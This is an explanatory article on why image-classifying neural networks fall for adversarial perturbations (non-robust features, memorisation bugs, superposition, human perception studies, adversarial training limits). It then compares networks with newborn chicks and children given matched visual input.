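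Whether an error like this is strong evidence for the alien-architecture explanation depends on what the alteration exploits. It could be a real pattern in the photographs that people overlook, or a quirk of one trained network.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its *loss*, the measure of how wrong its answers are. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss. For a network *f*, a picture *x* and its correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

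maximize L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Here L is the loss and ε is the limit that keeps the change small. A common limit for small photographs is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The usual method, projected gradient descent, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. Lu and colleagues used this attack to test their developmental schedule. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead.

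A made-up example shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each mostly random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every pixel is also shifted 0.03 brighter in pictures of cats and 0.03 darker in pictures of dogs. Guessing from a single pixel would be right about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of pixels, to 0.01. The shift stays at 0.03, so the average gives the right answer for 99.9% of pictures.

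An attacker can make this classifier call a cat a dog by darkening every pixel by 0.06. The average falls from about +0.03 to about −0.03, and the classifier labels 99.9% of cats as dogs. Each change is 6% of the noise already in the pixel. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the average by about 0.0006, a hundredth as much.

The same arithmetic applies to any classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The worst allowed change moves the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, because thousands of negligible contributions all push the same way. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over very small changes. Ian Goodfellow, one of Elsayed's co-authors, had proposed this linear explanation with other colleagues a few years earlier.

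### Patterns that predict the label but flip easily

The classifier in the example is fragile, but it isn't making a mistake in the usual sense, because the slight brightness really does distinguish cats from dogs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from relying on features like this.

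"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a *feature* as any function that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over the data is above zero. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. It predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can make it predict the wrong one.

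In the invented example, average brightness has a usefulness of 0.95, which the attack changes to −0.95. Suppose the pictures also contain an outline, measured as +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.80, and a change of 0.06 can reduce that only to 0.74. The outline is therefore robust, but it is less accurate than brightness. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the most accurate classifier gives the brightness of a typical picture about eight times as much weight as the outline. Training that rewards only correct labels pushes a network toward that classifier.

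To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Then they chose a target class for each training picture and altered the pixels slightly until the network gave the target as its answer. They labelled each altered picture with its target class, so a picture that a person would still plainly see as a frog might be labelled "ship". Finally, they trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered ones.

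They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, the target was random, so the visible object was unrelated to the label. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so, for example, all the pictures labelled "ship" might show frogs. A network that learned from the visible objects in the second version would systematically misclassify ordinary pictures. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test pictures that the new networks got right, including for a restricted version of ImageNet.

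| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with fixed target labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new networks had never received a picture labelled "ship" that a person would call a ship. Only the alteration linked those pictures to real ships, so it must contain something that unaltered photographs of ships also contain. The visible objects could account for a small part of the 63.3%, because the alteration may slightly change features that people also use. They cannot account for the 43.7%, because in that version relying on them would have led to the wrong answer.

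The patterns that adversarial examples exploit are in the photographs, and the training objective rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. This is evidence for the diet explanation. Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability "a fundamentally human phenomenon", because people decided that two pictures count as alike if they look alike to a person.

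This account also explains why attacks *transfer*, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

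They then tried to remove the non-robust features from the data by rebuilding each training picture so that it contained mainly what an attack-resistant network responds to. A network trained on the rebuilt pictures, with no attacks during training, resisted attacks much better. That result has held up less well than the relabelling experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger and more reliable set of attacks. With a limit of 4/255, a network trained on rebuilt pictures got only 12.4% of CIFAR-10 right. Li and colleagues also report that the result depends a good deal on whether training includes randomly cropped or flipped copies.

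*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same distinction to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can mislead a network on unaltered images, and identifies a set of ordinary test images on which attack-resistant networks do better than standard ones. So a feature that helps on average can evidently hurt on particular images.

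### Attacks that neither transfer nor teach

The relabelling experiment shows that some attacks use real patterns, but Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that others don't. He trained eleven ResNet18s that differed only in their random starting weights, then attacked one of them. At each step of the attack, he altered the picture to push that network toward the wrong answer while keeping the other ten on the right one. An alteration that relied on a pattern all the networks had learned would have misled the other ten too.

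With a limit of 8/255, his attack succeeded on the first network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the standard attack. When he tried the altered pictures on a freshly trained ResNet18, the standard attack produced the intended wrong answer 52.1% of the time, and his did so 0.8% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on pictures from the standard attack got 23.7% of ordinary test pictures right, while one trained on pictures from his attack got 2.5%, well below chance. His alterations contained nothing that another network could use, so this network learned from the visible objects and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

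He also built a problem whose data contain no fragile pattern. Every picture is entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted nearly all of them, a change of 0.01 made it give the wrong answer to almost every test picture.

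To fit a wrongly labelled white square, the network has to change its answer abruptly between that picture and the nearly identical ones around it, which leaves weak points everywhere. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The vulnerability is therefore an artifact, but architecture alone did not produce it. Nakkiran notes that it required noise in the pixels, errors in the labels, and enough training to memorise them.

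Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing the artifacts will not eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and learning, since the attacks that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the same division, separating attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

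### The training objective affects which patterns work

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a network predict labels but doubt that this makes them real features of the objects. A tiny mark in the corner of every picture of a ship would also predict the label. They reason that a pattern belonging to ships should help a network learn under other objectives too.

They compared ordinary training on labels with three objectives that use no labels. In *contrastive learning*, the network learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar internal activity. In *masked image modelling*, it learns to fill in missing patches. In *diffusion modelling*, it learns to remove noise from a picture. They trained each network on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. They divided the classifier's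 accuracy by the accuracy of a network trained on the full pictures with the same objective.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features alone gave 64.5% of the full accuracy when the network trained on labels, but no more than about 14% under contrastive learning and diffusion. Robust features gave between 77% and 88% under all three objectives. The comparison favours label training because the non-robust features came from a network trained on labels, but Li and colleagues found that non-robust features from the other kinds of network transferred just as poorly.

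Whether an attack transferred between networks also depended more on their training objective than on their architecture. Alterations made against a ResNet-50 trained on labels fooled a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 trained on labels, although the three architectures differ considerably. The same alterations mostly failed against a ResNet-50 trained with contrastive learning.

Li and colleagues present this as a correction to Ilyas and colleagues, and it does correct their account of what a feature is. It also supports the diet explanation of what causes the errors, since the objective is part of the training diet. However, networks trained with a different objective, without labels, were still vulnerable, though to different alterations. Li and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes partly from the data and partly from the model.

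### More features than dimensions

A third account is that the weakness might arise from how the network represents features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the activity of a layer. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent many more features. The *superposition* hypothesis is that the network fits them in by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This works as long as few features are present at once, because the overlap between any two is small.

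Suppose a layer has two units and must represent five features, so the network spaces their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature stands for whiskers, its reading rises to 0.31 when a neighbouring feature is fully active, even when there are no whiskers. The network can suppress this false reading by subtracting 0.4 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if both neighbours are fully active, the whisker reading is 0.62, which leaves 0.22 after the subtraction. The two neighbours rarely occur together in ordinary pictures, but an attacker can alter a picture to activate both, and the network then responds as if there were whiskers.

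In a large layer the overlaps are much smaller, but there are many more features to activate, so the effect adds up as it did over the 10,000 pixels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the connection in tiny networks but left open how far superposition explains real attacks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it may be the main cause.

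In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis had small networks compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, and varied how often each feature appeared in the data. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into the 20 units and became more vulnerable to attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. When they then trained the small networks on attacked inputs, the networks became more robust and packed in fewer features.

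Nobody can count the features in a real network, so the ResNet18 experiments used an indirect measure. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to re-express a layer's activity using a few features from a long list, and it should do worse when the layer packs in more features. The autoencoder did better on ResNet18s trained to resist attacks, and the improvement grew with their resistance. Attacked pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones, about 351 compared with 126 in the last stage of the network.

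Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not vary the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. They found that robust training goes along with less superposition in ResNet18, but the reduction could be a side effect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) pursues the same idea, also using small artificial models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a reason for the link. A non-robust feature that an attacker can flip adds to the loss during robust training and also tends to interfere heavily with other features, so dropping it removes both problems. On this account, explanations based on non-robust features and on superposition describe much the same weakness.

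Superposition depends partly on architecture, because it depends on how many units a layer has, but Gorton and Lewis kept that number at 20 and changed only the data. There is also no obvious reason for superposition to be peculiar to machines, since a brain has a limited number of neurons too.

In a 2020 essay titled *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that a pattern can be an artifact of the instrument and still carry information, a possibility that the choice between real features and mere bugs leaves out. Lens flare, for example, comes from the way light interacts with the lens of a working camera. It isn't part of the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. Non-robust features could similarly come from the way a network processes photographs and still be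 dependable enough to predict the label. If so, discarding them all would waste information, but trusting them without knowing how they arise would be risky. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the patterns depend on the objective, and the finding that they work on unaltered photographs.

### What people do with the same pictures

If non-robust features are in the photographs, people might respond to them too. Researchers have tested this in three ways, which measure different things.

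Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled images. Their first experiment used 48 "fooling" images, patterns that mean nothing to a person but AlexNet confidently labelled as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. About 200 people saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken from another pattern. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel", people tended to favour its first choice for 71% of the patterns. In another version, people picked from all 48 labels, and AlexNet's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns.

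Zhou and Firestone also tested altered pictures of ordinary things. For 73% of the handwritten digits that had fooled a network, people guessed the network's wrong answer more often than chance. But these alterations changed up to 14% of the pixels and were often easy to see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda. They add that this failure may be weak evidence about how people recognise objects, because the eye cannot detect such faint changes, whereas a network receives the exact pixel values.

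*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even the more modest claim, finding that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across individuals and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial cues, such as choosing "bagel" for something orange and round. Once the researchers controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement fell close to chance. In the guessing task, people can also say what a picture resembles without believing that it shows that thing, as with a cloud that looks like a dog. A network with a fixed list of labels cannot make that distinction.

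Elsayed and colleagues tested whether pictures altered to fool ten convolutional networks at once also lead people to make mistakes. They added a layer to each network that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the human eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". Pixels could change by up to 32 of 255 levels, which a person could notice but which would not make them mistake the animal if they had no time limit. As a control, some pictures had the alteration turned upside down, which removes most of its effect on networks.

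Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report results for the same design, apparently from the same participants. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the altered pictures than on the controls, perhaps partly because the pattern covered useful details. With unlimited time, people still made more mistakes on the altered pictures, 13.5% against 8.9%.

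Brief viewing limits feedback in the visual system, but it also makes people worse at recognising objects in general. These results could reflect either the loss of feedback or the loss of time, so they don't establish that feedback normally protects people.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 levels. In three experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named object, such as a cat. In the most informative experiment, the picture did not show a cat, but the changes pushed the networks toward "cat" for one version and "truck" for the other. People were asked about both cats and trucks for the same pair, so a preference for the sharper-looking version could not explain choices that changed with the question.

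On average, people chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even changes of 2 levels had a reliable effect. In the experiment with two different targets, people agreed with the alteration 52% of the time at that size, while a network not used to make the pictures agreed 85.3% of the time. When people were asked to name what an altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

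The patterns have some effect on people, but far too little to change what they think they are looking at. Zhou and Firestone's results show that people can often work out what a network responded to, but not that they share its error.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared alterations made with a convolutional network and with a vision transformer, both trained on the same data. The two kinds shifted people's choices in the predicted direction by 1.5 and 2.5 points, a difference too small to rank them. When people saw both kinds side by side, they picked the transformer's as more like the target 10 to 13 points more often than chance. The transformer's alterations tended to follow the edges of objects, and its shape bias was slightly higher, at 46.9% against 41.7%. Architecture thus affected how meaningful the alterations looked, but both architectures predicted people's choices to some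 degree. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore attribute the shared sensitivity mainly to the statistics of natural images, which people and networks both learn from.

### Training on attacked pictures

The most direct remedy is to attack a network while it learns. *Adversarial training* replaces each training picture with the worst version an attacker can find within the limit, and then adjusts the weights to get that version right:

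choose the weights that minimize the average of [the maximum over δ of L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)]

In the invented example, this training would teach the classifier to ignore the brightness and rely on the outline. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall from 99.9% to 90% but would stay at 90% under attack. Real networks also lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures when they become more robust.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures made by image generators, and fitted a formula to the results:

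loss = A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β + E

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, while E stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on the quality of the artificial pictures. Even with perfect pictures, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%.

They used the formula to decide how to allocate their computing power, then trained a network on 500 million pictures. It got 93.7% of ordinary test pictures right and 73.7% of pictures attacked within the usual limit of 8/255, up from the previous record of 71%. Getting close to 90% on attacked pictures by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimated would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

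To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had misclassified. The people also got many of them wrong. Assuming that people would get all the other pictures right, the researchers estimated human accuracy at 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

They judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced a clear image of something else, and most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. An attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use. Sometimes it changes them enough to turn the picture into one of another animal, and then it makes little sense to call the network's answer an error.

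The estimate of human performance is rough because it comes from three raters, all on the research team, and from pictures designed to fool a network. Pictures designed to fool people might push their score below 90%. But without the invalid pictures, the network scored 79.5% and people an estimated 96.5%, a gap too large for these limitations to explain.

More recent work on scale mostly uses milder tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen collections beat others trained on far more images. But the attacks were random noise, masks, common corruptions and changes of style, none of which involves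 searching for the worst change to a particular picture. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a network would do in Bartoldson and colleagues' test.

Robust training changes the training diet substantially, and it removes a large part of the error while keeping the usual kind of architecture. People are more robust still, without ever practising on attacked pictures. The explanation could be an advantage in the human learner, such as the way the eye filters detail or the feedback in the visual cortex. It could also be the rest of the human diet, which includes moving, solid objects and many goals besides naming things. Veerabadran and colleagues list candidates of both sorts, and each has some support because networks became more robust when researchers added it.

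### Which part of the vulnerability each account explains

Non-robust features best explain the attacks that transfer, in which altered pictures fool networks with different architectures. They also explain how a new network can learn from pictures with apparently wrong labels. Because these patterns help predict labels, a network with a better architecture would still tend to use them if it were trained only for accuracy. Li and colleagues found that changing the objective alters which patterns work. This part of the vulnerability comes mostly from the training diet.

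The attacks that do not transfer need another explanation. Nakkiran's eleven networks had the same architecture, photographs and objective, but differed in their random starting weights, so neither the architecture nor the training diet can determine which of these attacks will work on a given network. They may still determine how many such weak points a network has, since wrong labels and long training created them in the example of the black and white squares.

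Superposition could underlie both. It can explain why the alterations look like noise, since they activate many features whose only connection to the target is an overlap in direction. It also suggests why making a network robust tends to reduce its performance elsewhere, because a network that packs in fewer features has less capacity for everything else. The evidence that superposition is the main cause in full-sized networks is still indirect.

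None of the three explains why people resist changes that defeat most networks. The small effects on human choices suggest that people see the patterns but give them very little weight. It is unknown whether a network would learn to do the same from a human training diet. The developmental schedule made a network more resistant, but only in tests with changes about thirty times smaller than the 8/255 that people mostly withstand.

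## Giving animals, children and machines the same input

People can still recognize pictures after changes that make most networks fail, and they learned to see from moving, solid things instead of labelled photographs. Experiments that only retrain networks cannot show whether that difference in experience explains people's advantage. A few research groups have therefore given a network the same input as an animal or child, or as close to it as they could manage. These studies match the data and, roughly, the input format, but seldom the learning objective, because nobody knows what quantity, if any, a young brain optimizes as it learns.

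### One object in a white box

Controlled rearing needs an animal that, like a chicken, can see and walk soon after birth and can do without its mother. In a 2013 experiment, Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move each one into its own white plastic box, 66 cm by 42 cm, with monitors on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape about 8 cm across, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds on one monitor or the other.

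Young chicks *imprint* on a conspicuous moving thing they see early on, normally the hen, which means they become attached to it and try to stay near it. Wood used this to test the chicks in the second week, when one monitor showed the object the chick had imprinted on and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A camera recorded where the chick went, and a trial counted as correct if it spent more time beside the first object.

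In the test trials, the object the chick already knew appeared from twelve ranges of angles, eleven of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the range at which the chick had seen its own object. In most trials, the wrong object was therefore the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% correct from the familiar angles and 69% from new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

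### Networks in a copy of the box

Lee and colleagues then rebuilt the box in a video game engine. A virtual agent with a camera on its head wandered around inside and recorded 10,000 small pictures for each of four versions of the rearing (two objects, each from two ranges of angles). A ResNet-18 learned without labels from the pictures of only one version, so it saw one object from one range of angles, as a chick had. Two of the three training methods were contrastive, comparing altered copies of one picture. The third was an *autoencoder*, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the picture from that list.

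A trained network of this kind cannot walk over to a monitor, so the researchers tested it differently. They froze its weights, put a simple classifier on top, and trained the classifier to distinguish the two objects in labelled pictures taken from some angles. Then they tested it on the other angles. When the classifier was trained on ten of the twelve ranges of angles, all three methods did as well as the chicks or better. When it was trained on only one or two, the contrastive methods still did about as well as the chicks.

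Convolutional networks have an advantage on such a task because their filters already treat neighbouring pixels as belonging together. Vision transformers lack this built-in assumption and are reputed to need far more data. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained them on 80,000 pictures from the simulated box. The transformers learned to give similar activity to pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of one another and different activity to the rest. Transformers of four sizes matched or beat the chicks. A convolutional network with the same training objective did 7.3 percentage points better than the transformers, and 19.6 points better than another transformer that learned by filling in missing pieces of video. The architecture affected the score, but none of these networks failed the task.

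Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, measured how much of the score comes from the architecture before any learning. The table gives the classifier's percent accuracy on angles it had not learned from.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive pictures | 52.5 | 77.2 |
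| 10 layers, contrastive learning on single pictures | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| 34 layers, contrastive learning on single pictures | 76.1 | 80.3 |

Deeper networks did better before training and gained less from the box. Here too, structure and data could partly substitute for each other. Gradient descent normally sends an error signal backwards through the whole network, which brains probably don't do, but a version in which each block of layers learned from its own local objective also reached the chicks' level.

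The 2024 study also compared errors, which bears most directly on the diet explanation. The researchers correlated each network's performance across the twelve ranges of angles with the chicks' performance. With one exception, the networks that learned from successive pictures matched the average chick at least as closely as individual chicks did. Convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same object the chicks were raised with tended to do badly at the same angles as the chicks.

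### What the classifier adds

The claim that machines did "as well as the chicks" is weaker than it sounds, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects. A chick had never seen the second object before its first test, and nobody told it which was which. An untrained 34-layer network with such a classifier scores 76.1%, higher than the 69% the chicks scored from new angles. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the network's is the percentage of pictures labelled correctly and the chicks' is the percentage of trials in which the animal lingered in the right place.

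In the transformer study, Pandey and colleagues also tried a test closer to the chicks' situation. They trained a small add-on, without labels, to rebuild pictures of the one familiar object from the transformer's activity. Then they presented both objects and counted the transformer as correct when the add-on rebuilt the familiar one with less error. The transformer scored 62.1%, clearly better than guessing but below the chicks.

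It is also uncertain whether the networks learned what they knew from the box. When the 2024 team trained the same kinds of network on footage from cameras worn by adults in daily life, some did better on the chicks' task than those trained on the box and some did worse, but overall the scores were similar. The shared pattern of hard angles would be stronger evidence if networks trained on everyday footage did not show it.

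Wood concluded in 2013 that the machinery for recognising objects from any angle is inborn. He and his co-authors now say that the chicks' behaviour requires only an inborn ability to learn from the order in which they see things. This removes one argument for inborn knowledge of objects. It doesn't show that the chicks learned the skill, because a network can learn from data a skill that an animal already has at hatching.

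### Chicks on a poor diet

The comparison still missing is a living brain raised on a machine's input, and experiments with chicks supply part of it. In experiments reviewed by Pandey and colleagues, chicks raised with an object that moved too fast formed a distorted memory of it and could not recognise it from new angles. Chicks raised with an object that moved jerkily failed even simple tests of colour and shape. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes raising some chicks with a solid-looking object and others with an object without surfaces. The chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. So an animal with healthy eyes and a healthy brain can still grow up with recognition failures if its visual diet is unnatural, which is broadly what the diet explanation predicts.

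Networks fail in different ways, however. The contrastive networks in the simulated box learned from single pictures, out of sequence, and still did well on the task. A chick raised on unconnected stills would presumably have failed. A learner can therefore do without smooth motion if its objective supplies a substitute, such as the artificially altered copies. Networks whose objective relies on time may be more like chicks. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* uses the line drawings to argue that transformers and chicks share limits of this sort.

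### When the machine has to walk

A chick also has to want to be near its object and has to find its way there. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, raised 312 simulated chicks that moved through the virtual box on their own. All had the same architecture, with two convolutional layers for seeing and another network for choosing movements, but each began with different random weights. They received no outside reward, only an internal one for novelty, for example when they failed to predict what they would see next.

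| | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent beside the imprinted object, with the other monitor blank | 88% | 59% |
| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the machines reliably preferred the wrong object, the one that looked more like what they had seen in training. The rest varied in their behavior. When Pak and colleagues plotted each subject's results over the twelve ranges, most chicks fell close together, while the machines were widely scattered.

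The machines had the same architecture and were placed in the same box, so their differences must come from their starting weights and the paths those weights led them to take. Chicks also differ in their brains and movements, yet nearly all of them reached the same result. Pak and colleagues suspect that biological brains have developmental programs that limit learning to a few useful outcomes. That would be a difference in the learner, which fits Zador's picture of evolution as an outer loop that has already done part of the training. Pak and colleagues doubt that vision is the problem, since similar convolutional networks learned to recognise the object when they were simply given the pictures.

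The objective is another possible cause of the gap. Chicks are drawn to what they know, but these machines were rewarded for seeking what was new, so they had little reason to settle beside the familiar object. Machines with one kind of curiosity spent 67% of the time beside the imprinted object, while those with another kind spent 50%, no better than chance. *Solving the origins of knowledge*, a later paper apparently from the same group, reports that networks in virtual animals did develop imprinting when they learned by reducing their prediction errors over time. If that result holds up, part of the 2023 gap probably came from the objective the machines were given, since the box and what it showed were the same. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* applies the same method to a harder task, recognising an object against backgrounds the animal has never seen.

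### Learning words from a child's camera

Researchers can record what a child sees and hears, though they cannot raise the child in a controlled environment. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 60 hours of video from one child's head-mounted camera, together with the words spoken nearby. Much like CLIP, the network learned to represent each utterance as similar to the picture that accompanied it and different from other pictures. "Ball" is heard more often when a ball is in view, so over thousands of examples the network came to associate the word with pictures of balls. Psychologists call this *cross-situational learning*, and some think that children learn their first nouns this way. The network could match words to pictures from the child's own life and also to photographs of objects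 it had never seen.

In October 2026, Frank, Tan and colleagues published a much larger version, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, which used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. At roughly 4,000 waking hours a year, this is about seven months of one child's waking life.

Each model had a pretrained vision network, whose weights stayed fixed, and learned only to link the network's activity to words. Some of the vision networks had trained on about 1.7 billion curated pictures from the internet, and others only on the children's video. In the test, which covered 60 common objects, the model was given a word and had to pick the matching photograph out of four. The best model with internet-trained vision got 81.6% right, where guessing gives 25%. Models with child-trained vision beat guessing once they had enough data, but they did far worse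 than those with internet-trained vision at every data size.

The test photographs came from the internet, which may have favored networks trained on internet images. Frank and colleagues therefore built a second test from frames of the children's own recordings, and the internet-trained vision networks still did much better. The child-trained networks could tell a ball from a shoe, since every vision network sorted the clean test photographs almost perfectly. They seem to have trouble during word learning, when the object that a parent names is one of many in a cluttered, shaky frame.

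Most of the speech the children heard did not help the models. A commercial AI model classified about 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible at that moment, though a check against human raters put the true share nearer 16%. The best model scored 88.8% when trained on those utterances alone, higher than when trained on all of them. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed them. A toddler who follows a speaker's attention can pick out many of those moments as they happen. So two learners can receive the same recording and learn from very different parts of it, and the recording shows only what was available to learn from.

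The pace of learning also differed. The researchers converted hours of video into months of life and compared the models with parents' reports of their children's vocabulary. The models began to learn from very little data and improved steadily. At their first birthday, children recognise few of the 40 test words that the parents' reports cover, although they have already had more hours of input than the whole data set contains. In their second year they quickly pull ahead of the models. A harder vocabulary test for ages five to twelve showed the same contrast, as the best model scored 48% and the children's scores rose much more steeply.

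The comparison is rough because the models went through shuffled pairs many times, so their curves show the effect of more data rather than maturation. Still, a network whose learning ability never changes is unlikely to produce a late spurt on its own. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention and social understanding mature while the child is learning words. If so, the child's architecture changes during training, which the usual comparison of two fixed learners leaves out.

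### A second result from the same cameras

Six months earlier, another paper co-authored by Frank and based on the same collection of recordings had reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on 868 hours from 34 children.

Their network receives one video frame and a random tenth of the patches from another frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the missing patches. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the later frame add only information about how the camera and the objects have moved. Training therefore pushes the network to separate appearance from motion.

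The researchers then get answers from the network by changing its input and looking at its prediction. To find the outline of a cup, they move one patch of the cup slightly to the side in the second frame. The pixels that the network predicts will move with the patch make up the cup. To judge depth, they give the network left-eye and right-eye views and measure how far each point shifts between them. They never give it labelled examples of cups or distances.

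The model judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. It followed points through a video and outlined objects nearly as well as specialised systems trained with labels. Training on 132 hours of video from one child gave similar results on most tasks. So did a single pass through that child's video in order of age, shuffled only within periods of a day or less, which is much closer to how a child receives visual input.

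This conflicts less than it first appears to with the October result, in which vision learned from children's video was the weak link, because the two studies tested different tasks. Aw and colleagues tested motion, depth, object boundaries and simple physics, and they say their model leaves open how children learn what things are called. Frank and colleagues tested names. A system may be able to locate the edges of a cup exactly without being able to group it with other cups.

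The training objectives also differed. The vision networks in the October study learned from the children's video with DINOv3, a method that rewards consistent activity for different views of one still image. Aw and colleagues also tried DINOv3 on that kind of video, and their own network followed motion better. Frank and colleagues' finding therefore covers only what one successful method learns from a child's view, and another objective might learn more. Nobody has yet tested this directly by building the October word learner on the April network.

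The April title uses the word "efficient", but Aw and colleagues compared their network with other AI systems and assumed that people would be close to perfect on such tasks. They acknowledge that detailed comparisons with children are lacking, so their paper shows that a few months' worth of video can be enough to learn these skills, but not that the network learns them as a child does.

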